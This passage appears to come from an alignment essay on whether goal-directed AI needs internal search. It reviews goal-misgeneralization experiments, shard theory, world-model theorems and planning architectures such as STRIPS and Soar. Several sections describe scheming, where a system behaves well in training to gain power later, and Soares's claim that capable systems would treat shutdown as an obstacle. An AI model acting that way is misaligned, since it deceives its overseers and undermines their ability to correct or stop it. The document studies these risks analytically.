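Researchers have found several pieces in language models that a search process could use. Arghal and colleagues found a coarse map in their maze-navigating model that included the approximate locations of the model and its goal. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) used less than 1% of the neurons in a layer to predict, moderately well, whether a model would answer a question correctly. Setting the top 1% to zero in one layer cut a model's score on a mathematics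 test from 75.2% to 37.0%, while doing the same to random neurons gave a score of 77.0%. Recall of facts changed by less than four percentage points. The researchers call these interventions preliminary, partly because the chosen neurons may overlap with ones that have large activations. An estimate of success could help a search process score its options, but it does not specify what the model is trying to achieve.

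Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, came closer to finding a goal. They gave a 32-billion-parameter coding model lists of two to four subtasks, such as checking a list of words for palindromes. They could read the next subtask from 122 attention heads, which bring in information from earlier text. Descriptions generated from those heads' activations three tokens before the model began writing the code for a subtask matched that subtask at least partly about 90% of the time. When they inserted the same activations while the model was writing in another programming language, it usually carried out the same subtask in that language.

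Blocking those 122 heads from reading the task left performance largely intact because other heads took over. Performance fell sharply only when the researchers blocked 250 heads. When they replaced what those 250 heads read from the task description, the model switched to the substituted subtask about 94% of the time. The results suggest that the model repeatedly rereads its instructions and compares them with the code written so far, instead of carrying a goal forward in its activations.

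This is strong evidence that the model had a subgoal that could be read and replaced, but weak evidence of search, since the model only had to pick the next unfinished item on a list. Goal-directedness also requires persistence, and models of this size did not reliably persist when the researchers put obstacles in their way. The goal came from the prompt, so anyone could have changed it by editing the prompt. Inspectors would care more about goals that nobody wrote in the prompt, and these were harder to read. When a prompt only implied a rule through examples, the same method named the rule correctly 36% of the time on average across 39 tasks.

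## The case that learned habits are enough

In Hubinger's account, the danger comes from a search process and the objective that guides it. Matthew Barnett denies premise 2 in "Malign generalization without internal search," arguing that a dangerous system could lack both. He uses "malign generalization" for cases where a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but produces an outcome so bad that people would rather it had failed completely. The general pattern is more commonly called goal misgeneralization.

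### The lander and the red crater

Barnett's agent runs in a loop. It observes the world, identifies which of several known situations it is in, and carries out the actions stored for that situation. Like the table of best exits in the warehouse, it never compares possible actions.

As an example, Barnett imagined training a network to land a spacecraft in a simple Moon-landing simulation. A landing pad is whatever ground lies between two flags, but in training every pad also happens to be red. The network could learn three rules:

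| Where the red ground is | Left thruster | Right thruster |
|---|---|---|
| to the left | 45% | 50% |
| to the right | 50% | 45% |
| directly below | 35% | 35% |

These rules earn full reward in training, so training does not correct them. If the pads are later blue and a nearby crater is red, the lander flies competently to the crater. Better sensors would not help, because the lander already locates red ground accurately. Although each rule concerns only the next thrust, the lander is goal-directed in the broad, outcome-based sense because it reaches red ground from many starting positions over many steps.

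Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* explains why such a system falls outside the 2019 definition of an optimizer. That definition covers selection, in which a system generates options and keeps the best. It leaves out control, in which a system such as a thermostat or the lander keeps responding to its current situation. Demski considers both worth studying and does not want to reserve the word "optimization" for either.

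Barnett's lander was a thought experiment, but Langosco and colleagues produced the same pattern in real networks. They trained an agent in the video game CoinRun to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end.

They also built a game that Barnett had suggested in 2019, in which an agent collects keys and earns a reward only for opening chests, which use up one key each. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, and twice as many keys as chests in the test. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of an attempt trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it already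 had.

To distinguish a wrong goal from lost ability, Langosco and colleagues calculated how likely it was that a policy moving through a small grid was heading for some goal square rather than following an arbitrary rule. A policy that kept going to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. One that had memorised a single path, and got lost when it started elsewhere, had a probability of about 0.07. The calculation uses only behaviour, so a lookup table could also count as goal-directed.

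The video-game agents were feedforward networks, which compute each action in one pass without a loop, so a long search is unlikely, though they could still perform a short one. Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization can occur without a learned optimizer and that their experiments do not address whether their networks contain one.

### How a wrong goal gets through training

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out when training can leave a wrong goal in place. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1 and that a share α of the training mazes distinguishes the intended goal from a substitute, such as "go to the corner" instead of "go to the cheese". A policy that pursues the substitute perfectly loses nothing in the other mazes and at most 1 in these, so its average loss is at most α. Real training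 stops somewhere short of the best possible average, within a margin ε. If

α ≤ ε

then training can stop at a policy with the wrong goal.

For example, if one training maze in 1,000 has its cheese away from the corner, α is 0.001. Training that stops once the average score is within 0.01 of the best possible could then accept a policy that ignores the cheese. If every maze after training has its cheese away from the corner, and ignoring it lowers the score by more than 0.8 each time, the same policy will average more than 0.8 below the best possible score.

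The proof shows that such a policy is possible, but not how likely training is to produce one. It makes no assumption about how the policy chooses its actions, so it applies to both stored responses and search. This supports Barnett's claim that search is not what makes a goal go wrong. The proof does not show whether a system without search could become capable enough to do serious harm.

### The argument from people

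In an earlier post, *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, Barnett argued that people can be dangerous but may not fit the 2019 definition of an optimizer, which requires a search guided by an explicitly represented objective. People spend most of their time walking about, talking or doing their jobs without any such search. When they do choose, they usually consider three or four options at most, and their choice depends mostly on the habits of thought that suggested those options. If people are dangerous without being optimizers in this sense, an AI system could be as well.

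One commenter objected that the most dangerous people, such as the planners of the 11 September attacks, do seem to search. Barnett agreed that someone who lists possible actions with their downsides and picks the one with the smallest downside would meet the definition, but said the argument was about more typical behaviour.

Another commenter compared three prisoners. The first thinks about escape all day. The second spends an hour a day gathering information and planning a breakout, but otherwise lives much like the third, who would walk out only if a door happened to be open. If a prison has five layers of security, each 90% reliable, the third prisoner has a 99.999% chance of staying inside. The second will eventually find a plan that defeats all five layers, only somewhat later than the first.

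The comparison weakens Barnett's argument, since that one hour is what makes the second prisoner dangerous. The human case shows that search can be a small part of what a dangerous agent does, but not that it can be absent. Rohin Shah agreed with Barnett and thought it very unlikely that most powerful AI systems would fit the 2019 definition. He concluded that the argument for danger does not depend on the definition, but the remedies do. For example, a tool that extracts a single objective from a network's weights would probably not work on a system like the second prisoner.

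### Subroutines that search

Barnett's January 2020 post also described a stronger agent with the same outer loop, but whose stored responses can be elaborate programs, such as one that proves a theorem or one that computes the fastest route to Paris. Barnett saw no fundamental limit to how competent such an agent could become.

A commenter replied that computing the fastest route to Paris is a search, and asked why humans evolved to search over actions if bundles of habits would have worked as well. Barnett answered that the search in this agent is only a tool, and that the failure comes from the outer loop that decides when to use it. The commenter had first thought Barnett meant agents with no search anywhere, and then withdrew the objection.

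The warehouse cart shows how this could happen. Suppose every medicine in training had a red label, and the cart learned to send any red-labelled parcel to the cold store. It passes that destination to an ordinary route planner. When a tin of paint arrives with a red label, the planner finds a route around every blocked corridor, and the cart delivers the paint to the cold store. An engineer examining the planner would find nothing wrong with it, since it finds the shortest route to whatever destination it receives.

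Hubinger tentatively holds that dangerous abilities require search. He accepted that simple systems can fail as the lander does, but he saw the stronger agent as an optimizer whose objective changes with the situation. Barnett replied with the example of a person who has instructions to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. An observer could invent an objective that this person maximises, but could also invent one for a pocket calculator, and neither objective would help explain how the person or the calculator works.

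Hubinger thinks a fixed list of situations and objectives would still be easy to read with the right tools. A system whose objectives and search keep changing each other, as seems to happen in people, would be harder to read.

Barnett's narrower claim still holds after this exchange, since a system with no search can competently reach an outcome nobody wanted, and a system with search can go wrong because of a rule outside the search. The stronger claim is that a system with no search anywhere could be as dangerous as a determined agent. It is still unproven, because Barnett's most capable agent relies on subroutines that search. Premise 2 may therefore be right about very capable systems, but an inspector who finds the part of a system that works out consequences may still not have found its goal.

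### Values as many small influences

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed a fuller account of goals that lie outside the planner. In their shard theory, a person's values are many separate influences on decisions, called shards, which are shaped by past rewards and become active in particular contexts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The smile triggers the brain's reward system, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. Similar thoughts then become more likely in similar situations, and a friendship shard forms.

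A shard can use planning without being a planner itself. For example, a baby's juice shard might become active when the baby sees a juice pouch. In the theory's terms, the shard then "bids" for plans that lead to juice, making the baby's general planning ability more likely to settle on one of them. Other shards might favour playing with a toy or getting an adult's attention. The resulting plan can be a compromise, and no single objective has to rank all the possibilities. The theory also holds that most shards concern things in the person's world model, such as juice, and not reward itself.

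On one reading of the theory, this arrangement does not last, because some shards come to act strategically in every context. A health shard might steer someone away from a sweet shop, so that the sweets shard never becomes active and no reward strengthens it. Over time the strategic shards would gain control. If so, a system that began as a bundle of habits could come to look more like the planner that Hubinger describes.

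Critics have asked how shards would combine into a coherent agent, and nobody has precisely defined a shard or worked out how to find one in a network. Geoffrey Miller objected that many human values are strongly heritable, which seems to conflict with the claim that they come from past rewards. Defenders reply that genes could influence values indirectly by changing how the brain learns. Even if Miller is right about where values come from, people could still have many context-dependent values.

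The maze network that had no single goal provides some evidence for such values. Mini and colleagues, including Turner, copied the activations of its eleven cheese-tracking channels from one maze into another. When the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, the copied activations changed where the network went, which suggests that those channels mainly carry the cheese's location. This fits the idea of separate influences that researchers can adjust one at a time. But the network is small, and the experiment does not test whether such influences can direct a planner.

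### Clean and messy goal-directedness

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, places systems driven by habits at the messy end of a spectrum. In a messy system, goal-directedness comes from a tangle of habits, impulses and desires, and it is hard to tell which parts are goals and which are beliefs or abilities. In a clean one, the goal sits in one place, and a general engine of knowledge and reasoning works towards whatever goal is there. Carlsmith says he is not fully clear on the distinction and suspects that humans are somewhere in the middle.

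Carlsmith expects demand for flexibility to push AI systems towards the clean end. A person given a description of an unfamiliar task can often do it decently at the first attempt by reasoning about which steps would achieve it. Developers want AI systems that can do the same across many tasks and adapt to new obstacles. Explicit reasoning from ends to means suits that purpose, while local habits tend to fail when conditions change.

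Learned habits are faster than explicit planning, so a bond trader with well-trained instincts will often do better than one who reasons through every trade, although the same instincts could misfire in cryptocurrency markets. Carlsmith thinks that even somewhat superhuman AI systems will plausibly remain messy to some extent, because every real system has limited computing power and experience. That would not make them safe, since people are messy too and some seek power.

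Messiness is also a problem for Wentworth's proposal to replace a system's target. Carlsmith imagines two equally able applicants for a job on a factory farm. One is an animal-rights advocate who plans to donate the wages, and the other loves the work. The advocate will probably do the job worse despite trying hard, because compassion affects how people handle the animals as well as what they want. If an AI system's values and abilities are mixed in this way, changing its goal could damage its abilities or leave much of the old behaviour in place.

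Some dangers may still require a cleaner system. Carlsmith tentatively suggests that scheming does. A scheming system behaves well in training as part of a strategy to gain power later. Its good behaviour has to depend on a calculation that behaving well serves this strategy, and it must be ready to stop when the strategy requires it. Fixed habits of good behaviour would not allow that. Premise 2 is therefore much more plausible for scheming than for the lander's kind of failure.

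### What an inspector could miss

A method that looks for one stored objective could fail on a messy system even if it reads the network accurately. Langosco and colleagues found a small example in CoinRun. They trained an agent with two learned parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates to positions beside the wall at the end of the level, and the coin made no noticeable difference to them. An inspector who took those estimates to be the agent's goal would expect it to stop at the wall. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent went through it in all 114 cases where it got that far.

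Researchers can test behaviour in situations that separate possible goals without finding an objective inside the agent. Changing the training can also help, and doesn't require finding one either. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to pursue it.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried to find such situations automatically. Their method uses a second program that keeps choosing the mazes where the policy falls furthest short of the best possible score, so a policy that ignores the cheese soon faces mazes where the cheese is far from the corner. They proved that an ideal version of this method rules out goal misgeneralization, up to a small margin, in any mix of the mazes it can draw on. Existing versions reduced the problem in simple grid worlds but did not always remove it.

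The guarantee applies whether or not the policy plans, and nobody has to predict which wrong goal it might learn. But situations that would expose the wrong goal must be possible in training, and the reward must be correct when they occur. If a lander's simulator contains only red pads, no choice of training levels would expose the fault.

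## The case that ability matters and design does not

People who hold the fourth view judge a system by the outcomes it can reliably reach, however it reaches them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave an early example in *A Cure for the Common Code?* (1977). The designer of a chess program remarked that a rival program thinks it should get its queen out early. The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board, but no line of the rival's code stated such a rule. The habit emerged from the program's other computations.

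Dennett was reviewing a book by Jerry Fodor, who held that thinking consists of operations on representations in the mind. Fodor replied in *Psychosemantics* (1987) that a system can follow a rule without representing it, but must represent any thought that takes part in its reasoning. The two positions are compatible. An opponent only needs to know what the queen will do, while an engineer who wants to remove the habit has no line of code to delete. Chess programs of the 1970s searched through possible moves, so the example shows that a planner can have an apparent goal that nobody wrote down, but not that a system can pursue goals without planning.

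### Wanting, judged from outside

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute applied this way of thinking to AI risk in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* (2023). At the time, some people took comfort from how little language models seemed to want anything. Soares argued that this apparent lack of wants was more or less the same fact as AI systems' poor performance on long projects.

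The essay uses "wanting" an outcome to mean almost exactly what goal-directedness means in the broad sense. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples. But if a blender spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might reasonably say that it wanted to, even if they knew nothing about how it worked.

A long task in the real world brings surprises. A system that drifts towards a new target after each one will rarely finish, so a system that finishes reliably must keep returning to the same target. Soares calls this almost tautological. He adds two claims with less support. The first is that the target need not be the one used in training, just as people invented birth control even though their desires once served reproduction. The second is that a system good at getting past obstacles will treat an attempt to shut it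 down as another obstacle.

Critics objected that the definition is too easy to satisfy. Ordinary software could query a language model for the best way to get X whenever something goes wrong, then carry out the answer. The combined system wants X in Soares's sense, but the same model would help equally well with Y, and anyone can change the target by editing the request. Defenders answered that this still counts as wanting, though of a safer kind, and that Soares had claimed only a correlation.

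Soares also argued that nobody can write a complete plan in advance for a large and chaotic world. A plan for a series of biology experiments would need a branch for every possible result, so something has to keep reasoning as the results come in. Critics accepted this but doubted that the reasoner must care about the final result. During a six-month project, for example, a person could rate each hour of an AI's work by how promising it looked. Training on those ratings would reward actions that look good to the reviewer within the hour, and the long-term aim would stay with the reviewer. Nobody has established how much such training would reduce performance.

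A later review of Soares's essay listed other ways to avoid the danger. A system could want both to finish a project and to act with integrity, and put integrity first when the two conflict. Developers could shape its wants so that turning on people never appeals to it. Or people could decline to build systems that work alone on long tasks.

Soares's argument is convincing when applied to the model, software and people taken together, because some part of that arrangement has to keep the target fixed. The claim about shutdown needs more support. A system can find another way when one approach fails and still stop when told to, and we can't tell from its success rate on long tasks which events it treats as obstacles. Two equally able systems could therefore differ in how dangerous they are, depending on where their targets come from and what their training rewarded.

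### What an agent's choices reveal about its world

Soares made no claim about how a capable system works internally. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that a system's ability does imply something about how it works internally, at least in a simplified setting.

The setting is a world with a finite number of states and at least two actions. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. The agent sees exactly which state it is in. Its policy takes in the history so far and a goal, and always gives the same action for the same inputs.

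The simplest goals are to be in one of a given set of states now, at the next step, or eventually. A goal can also require a particular action. A sequence of n simple goals has depth n. Goals can be joined by "or", and the combined goal has the depth of its longest sequence. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot whose goal is either to repair a machine through a series of steps or to find an engineer and report the fault.

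The theorem assumes that the agent is competent but not perfect. For every goal up to depth n,

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent succeeds)

where δ is the failure rate. If the best possible agent would succeed 60% of the time and δ is 0.2, this agent must succeed at least 48% of the time. This condition is the regret bound. From such an agent's policy alone, an observer can calculate an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

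|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The estimates together form a world model. They become more accurate as the agent fails less often or can handle deeper goals. Even an agent with δ = 0.9 must encode an accurate model if it stays within that bound on deep enough goals.

### Reading a probability from a change of mind

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose that a warehouse cart has to push through a sticky door that opens on 30% of pushes. An observer who does not know this figure gives the cart a goal that it can satisfy in either of two ways:

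- turn left first, and then have the door open at most k times in 100 pushes
- turn right first, and then have the door open more than k times in 100 pushes

The cart can't influence the door, so whether its first turn is a good choice depends on how often the door will open. The observer repeats the question with different values of k.

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Better first turn |
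|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.6% | 98.4% | right |
| 28 | 37.7% | 62.3% | right |
| 29 | 46.2% | 53.8% | right |
| 30 | 54.9% | 45.1% | left |
| 31 | 63.3% | 36.7% | left |

The best possible agent switches from right to left at k = 30. The observer subtracts 0.5 from 30, divides by 100 and gets 0.295, close to the true value of 0.3. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives the whole model.

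An imperfect agent may switch slightly too early or too late. With δ = 0.2, it may take the worse bet only if that bet's chance is at least 80% of the better one's. This holds at k = 29 and k = 30 but not at 28 or 31, so the agent must switch at 29, 30 or 31, and the estimate must lie between 0.285 and 0.305. The general formula gives a looser bound, guaranteeing an error of at most about 0.05 for a hundred pushes. These make a goal of depth 201, because each push takes two steps, one to reach the door and push it and one for the outcome, and the first turn adds one more.

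It guarantees much less about rare events. For an event that happens once in 1,000 attempts, the permitted error at the same depth and failure rate is about 0.0035, more than three times the event's probability. A very capable agent could therefore have a poor model of unusual accidents.

Agents that look only one step ahead are an exception. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect agent of this kind need not reveal anything about the probabilities. It only has to pick the best action, and the same action can be best whether it works 90% of the time or 20%. If all actions have the same effects, every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

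Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random experience and gave them goals involving up to 50 attempts. The average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, yet the method still worked well on average. But these agents planned with an explicit world model, so the experiment shows that the method can recover a known model. It does not test whether agents trained without a world model acquire one.

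### Chance, hidden states and uneven ability

Real agents often choose partly at random and see only part of their surroundings. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. For agents that choose at random, the proof requires δ to be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin for its first turn gets at least half the best possible chance on every bet, even though its choices reveal nothing.

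When the result is extended to hidden states, a perfect agent can need its knowledge of the world for only one decision. Suppose every place in the warehouse looks the same to the cart. The cart must still know how often the door opens to make the right first turn, because the goals concern the door's real state. After that turn it can wander at random, because the goals have no deadline and it will eventually reach the door and push it 100 times. It may even reach a goal without knowing it. Cifuentes notes that a time penalty might make the result false, and that if the goals concerned only what the agent can see, a blind agent could be perfect while knowing nothing about the world.

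In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) considered agents that bet on future observations and need to do well only on average. If an outcome has an 80% chance, a bet on it succeeds 80% of the time and a bet against it 20% of the time. An agent that bets against it with probability w therefore falls short of the best possible success rate by a fraction 0.75w. If its average shortfall on such bets is 0.03, it bets wrongly only 4% of the time. Nayebi used this to prove that if two histories end in the same observation but call for opposite confident bets, an agent that does well on both must remember which one happened. Yes-or-no bets show only which outcome is likelier, so recovering the probabilities takes a series of bets at different odds.

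These results depend on which tasks the agent does well. Nayebi points out that no such theorem shows that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that wide competence itself has limits. An imperfect agent whose actions depend only on the current state and the goal will exceed any given failure rate below 1 on some sufficiently deep goal, because small shortfalls multiply. An agent that achieves 99% of the best possible chance of success on each of 300 independent sub-goals has only about 5% of the best possible chance of completing them all. Richens and colleagues' theorem still holds at any fixed depth, but we cannot assume that one failure rate applies to goals of every length.

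Lu and colleagues therefore check one transition at a time. In a maze with 625 states, they put a key and a door where their method had certified the agent's model, and the agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door. When they put a pen and paper at uncertified places, the agent behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops. Certification requires the true probabilities, or good estimates of them, so it works better in a simulator than in an unfamiliar world.

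An agent with a single goal needs to know much less. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) assumes that an observer initially considers all possible worlds equally likely and then learns which policy is best for one reward function. With n states and m actions, the observer gains exactly n log₂ m bits of information. For 20 states and 5 actions that is about 46 bits, while a full model of the same world has 1,900 independent probabilities. This weakens the case for applying the 2025 theorem to danger, because a system that persistently pursues one unwanted outcome is dangerous even if it can't achieve thousands of others. It may need a good model only of the obstacles to that outcome.

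### Having a model without planning with it

Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that a policy encodes a world model but does not show what the agent uses that model for. They take the result as support for building explicit world models, as LeCun proposes. But the result gives no reason to think the model must be a separate part, since an observer can reconstruct it from the policy of any agent that meets the theorem's conditions, regardless of the agent's design.

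The bets in the proof show that an agent can have a world model without using it to make predictions. The 20-state world has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome. With 100 values of k for each, a table of 200,000 first moves covers every bet from a given starting state. After the first move, Cifuentes's random wandering is all the agent needs. This agent would do as well as possible on every goal the proof needs, and an observer could recover an accurate world model from it, yet it never predicts anything while acting. Whoever filled in the table had to know the probabilities, so the table contains that knowledge as stored answers.

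The theorem therefore supports a weaker version of premise 2 in the four-premise argument. An agent that can reach many different distant goals must have the information needed to work out consequences, but it need not work them out during the task. Some trained networks also store the results of planning in their policies, though far more compactly than a table would.

### Block's giant lookup table

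In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that behaviour does not settle whether a system is intelligent. He imagined programmers listing every sensible conversation of a certain length. A machine finds the conversation so far in the list and gives the next reply. It would pass for an intelligent speaker until the conversation exceeded that length, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, because all the intelligence belonged to the programmers.

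Block's machine shows that a system could, in principle, behave like a thinking one without having the same internal structure. If its replies persuaded people to hand over money or weapons, the harm would be the same as if the machine had thought of the replies itself. This favours the view that ability matters, provided the machine really has the ability.

In practice it could not. If a person can make any of 1,000 sensible remarks at each of 30 turns in a conversation, the table must hold a reply for each of 1,000³⁰ = 10⁹⁰ possible series of remarks. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Tables for goals grow even faster. Cifuentes calculates that the number of goals of depth n grows doubly exponentially, roughly as 2 to the power 2^(n × states × actions). In a world with two states and two actions, there are about 2²⁵⁶, or 10⁷⁷, goals of depth two.

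Any physical system that handles so many cases must therefore use regularities that the cases share. A short search program does this well, but so do local rules and the taxi network's goal compass. So the impossibility of Block's table is strong evidence against pure memorisation but much weaker evidence for planning.

### Does agent-like behaviour imply agent-like structure?

In 2019 the mathematician Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies an agent-like architecture, a question researchers now call the agent-like structure problem. "Agent-like structure" usually means something close to what LeCun or Hubinger describes. It includes a model of the world, a representation of the goal, and a process that uses the model to choose actions that serve the goal.

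Harwood and colleagues describe the need for a world model as one part of the problem, and researchers have made the most progress on that part. Some of Nayebi's results also concern how memory is organised. For instance, if two agents do almost perfectly on the same bets and remember nothing superfluous, they must sort histories into the same groups in memory, although they may label the groups differently. This result determines what information the agents hold, but not how they compute with it. None of these theorems shows that a capable agent must store its goal in one place or compare possible actions.

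A theorem covering those parts would have to limit the agent's size, since otherwise Block's table is a counterexample. It would also have to define search in a way that excludes compact rules of thumb but includes the clever shortcuts that Wentworth counts as search, and specify how varied the tasks must be. The lander's three rules are enough for a narrow range of tasks, but a small system facing a wide range might have room only for a general method. Nobody has proved how wide the range must be before a general method becomes necessary, or that one ever does.

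## Programs that pursued goals with and without a planner

Hand-coded programs offer a different kind of evidence from theorems, because their designers knew whether they contained a planning module and nobody has to guess from behaviour. If premise 3 is right, a program without one should fail wherever it has to work out consequences.

### Shakey and its planner

The Stanford Research Institute developed Shakey, a wheeled robot, between 1966 and 1972. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) describes a control system with five levels. The first level was the vehicle and its radio link to a computer. The second was a set of simple commands, such as rolling forward or tilting the camera, and the third was a set of prepared skills, such as pushing a box, each with its own routines for correcting errors. The fourth was a planner called STRIPS, and the fifth was PLANEX, which carried out the plans.

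STRIPS was an explicit planning module. It described the world as a list of logical statements and each action as a set of changes to that list.

| Action | Must be true before | Stops being true | Becomes true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go through a door from room r to room s | The robot is in r, and the door connects r and s | The robot is in r | The robot is in s |
| Push a box through a door from r to s | The robot and the box are in r, and the door connects r and s | The robot and the box are in r | The robot and the box are in s |

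Suppose the robot is in room 1, the only box is in room 2, and someone asks for a box in room 1. STRIPS first tries to prove that the goal is already true, and fails. It then looks for an action that would make it true, and finds pushing the box from room 2 to room 1. That action requires the robot to be in room 2, which becomes a new goal. The robot can achieve this immediately by going through the door. The plan is to go through the door and push the box into room 1. When several actions look relevant, STRIPS explores them as branches of a search tree.

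The team planned one experiment in detail and later filmed it. Someone types an instruction to block a certain doorway with a certain box. STRIPS, working from about 170 statements, produces a five-step plan that takes Shakey through two doors to the box. While Shakey is moving, the experimenters put another box in front of the second door. The camera routines find the obstacle, measure it and add it to the list of statements. STRIPS stores its plans in a general form, with blanks for the rooms and doors, so PLANEX can send Shakey through another room just by filling in the blanks differently. To plan the next task, clearing the door blocked by the new box, STRIPS reuses the first four steps of the stored plan.

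After every action, PLANEX looked for the latest step in the plan whose requirements were already met. It could therefore skip steps that had become unnecessary by chance and repeat steps that had failed. It called STRIPS again only when no part of the old plan would work.

Shakey did this in rooms that the team had prepared. The boxes were plain red, grey or white, and the lighting almost eliminated shadows, but the routine that checked for a clear path could still mistake floor texture, shadows or reflections for obstacles. *STRIPS, a retrospective* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1993) calls the planner extremely limited. It assumed that only one action could happen at a time, that actions took no time, and that nothing changed unless the robot changed it. It also assumed that an action changes only what its lists mention. This was a shortcut around the frame problem, the difficulty of stating in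 logic everything that an action does not affect. In practice the state of the world after an action often differed from the prediction, which is why the project needed PLANEX. PLANEX made no allowance for faulty sensor readings.

Shakey's planner, STRIPS, found action sequences that nobody had written down. But much of the robot's persistence came from other parts. The prepared skills corrected small errors, and PLANEX could get around the unexpected box without a new plan from STRIPS. If the team had removed STRIPS after the first task, the stored plan could still have taken Shakey between many pairs of rooms, provided that someone filled in the destination.

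### Look-ahead without a planner in Soar

Soar, which dates from the early 1980s, has no separate planner. It is a cognitive architecture, a fixed set of general-purpose parts from which people build agents for particular tasks. Laird (2022) explains in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* that planning in Soar comes from the same process that makes every other decision.

A Soar agent's skills take the form of if-then rules. These rules act on a working memory, which holds the agent's perceptions, goals and intermediate results. An operator is anything the agent can choose to do, from turning a wheel to recalling a fact. If the warehouse cart ran on Soar, it would repeat this cycle:

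1. The cart adds its latest perceptions to working memory.
2. Rules propose operators that suit the situation. At a junction they propose three, one for each exit.
3. Other rules compare the proposals, for instance by marking one exit as better than another or rejecting an exit outright.
4. A fixed procedure reads these preferences and selects one operator.
5. Further rules apply the operator, by sending a command to the motors or by changing working memory.

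All the rules that match the situation fire in parallel, so a familiar decision takes a single pass through the cycle.

The cycle stalls when the agent lacks the knowledge to continue. There may be no proposals, several proposals with no basis for choosing, or a selected operator that no rule can carry out. Laird calls each of these an impasse. Soar handles each one by opening a substate, a separate workspace where the whole cycle runs again to resolve the impasse. Earlier accounts call the substate a subgoal.

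If the cart has no rules for comparing exits, it reaches a three-way tie, which opens a substate. There it simulates taking each exit, using rules that predict where the exit leads, and checks how far each predicted junction is from the loading bay. If a predicted junction presents another choice the cart can't resolve, a second substate opens below the first, so the cart searches a tree of possible routes. The kind of search depends on the agent's knowledge of how to judge positions, and it can amount to alpha-beta search, a standard method in chess programs.

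As soon as the substate produces a preference that breaks the tie, Soar deletes the substate and the cart moves. If someone closes two of the exits while the cart is still comparing them, only one proposal remains, and the cart takes that exit without finishing the comparison.

Soar also turns each result into a lasting rule, through a learning process called chunking. It traces back through the rules that led to the result to find which facts about the original situation they depended on. Those facts become the new rule's conditions, and the result becomes its action. The cart might learn that at junction 12, if the destination is the bay and the corridor beyond the middle exit is open, the middle exit is best. The next time it meets those conditions, the new rule fires in step 3, so no tie arises and the cart doesn't look ahead. This is amortised planning without a separate training phase,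 because the cart stores the results of its planning as it works.

The learned rule is safer than the warehouse's table of best exits because it applies only when the corridor is open. If the cart perceives that a crate has closed the corridor, the rule no longer matches, the tie returns and the cart looks ahead again. But if the original look-ahead did not check that the corridor was open, the learned rule would lack that condition and the cart would head for the crate.

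Soar handles long tasks through the same kind of impasse. If no rule directly carries out an operator such as "fetch the box", the agent uses the substate to break it into finding the box, going to it, picking it up and returning, and can break those steps down further. Nobody has to fix the sequence in advance. Rewards can also adjust an agent's preferences. This learning is model-based when it happens during look-ahead and model-free when it happens in the ordinary cycle.

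Soar therefore counts against premise 3, at least if a planning module has to be a separate part. A defender could reply that the substate mechanism is a planning module, because designers built it and look-ahead depends on it. That fairly describes what the mechanism can do, but it makes the premise useless to an inspector, because every Soar agent has the mechanism, including agents that use it only to break commands into steps or recall past examples. The inspector would have to read an agent's rules, including those it has learned, to find out whether it looks ahead.

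### Goals as ordinary memories in ACT-R

The psychologist John Anderson's ACT-R is about as old and as widely used as Soar, but people mostly use it to model human thought. At each step, an ACT-R model compares its rules with the contents of a few small buffers, such as the current goal, visual input and the last fact retrieved from memory. It picks the matching rule with the highest expected usefulness. That rule may start a movement, trigger another retrieval or change the goal. With practice, a model can merge two rules that fire in succession and skip the memory retrieval between them, much as chunking removes look-ahead in Soar.

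This cycle has no planner either, so a model that plans does so by managing its goals. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, for example, three discs of different sizes are stacked on the first of three pegs, and the player must move them to the third peg one at a time without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The large disc cannot move until the other two are on the middle peg, so the model sets a goal of moving the medium disc there. The small disc must first move to the third peg, which it can do immediately. The model must then return to its goal for the medium disc, and later to its goal for the large one.

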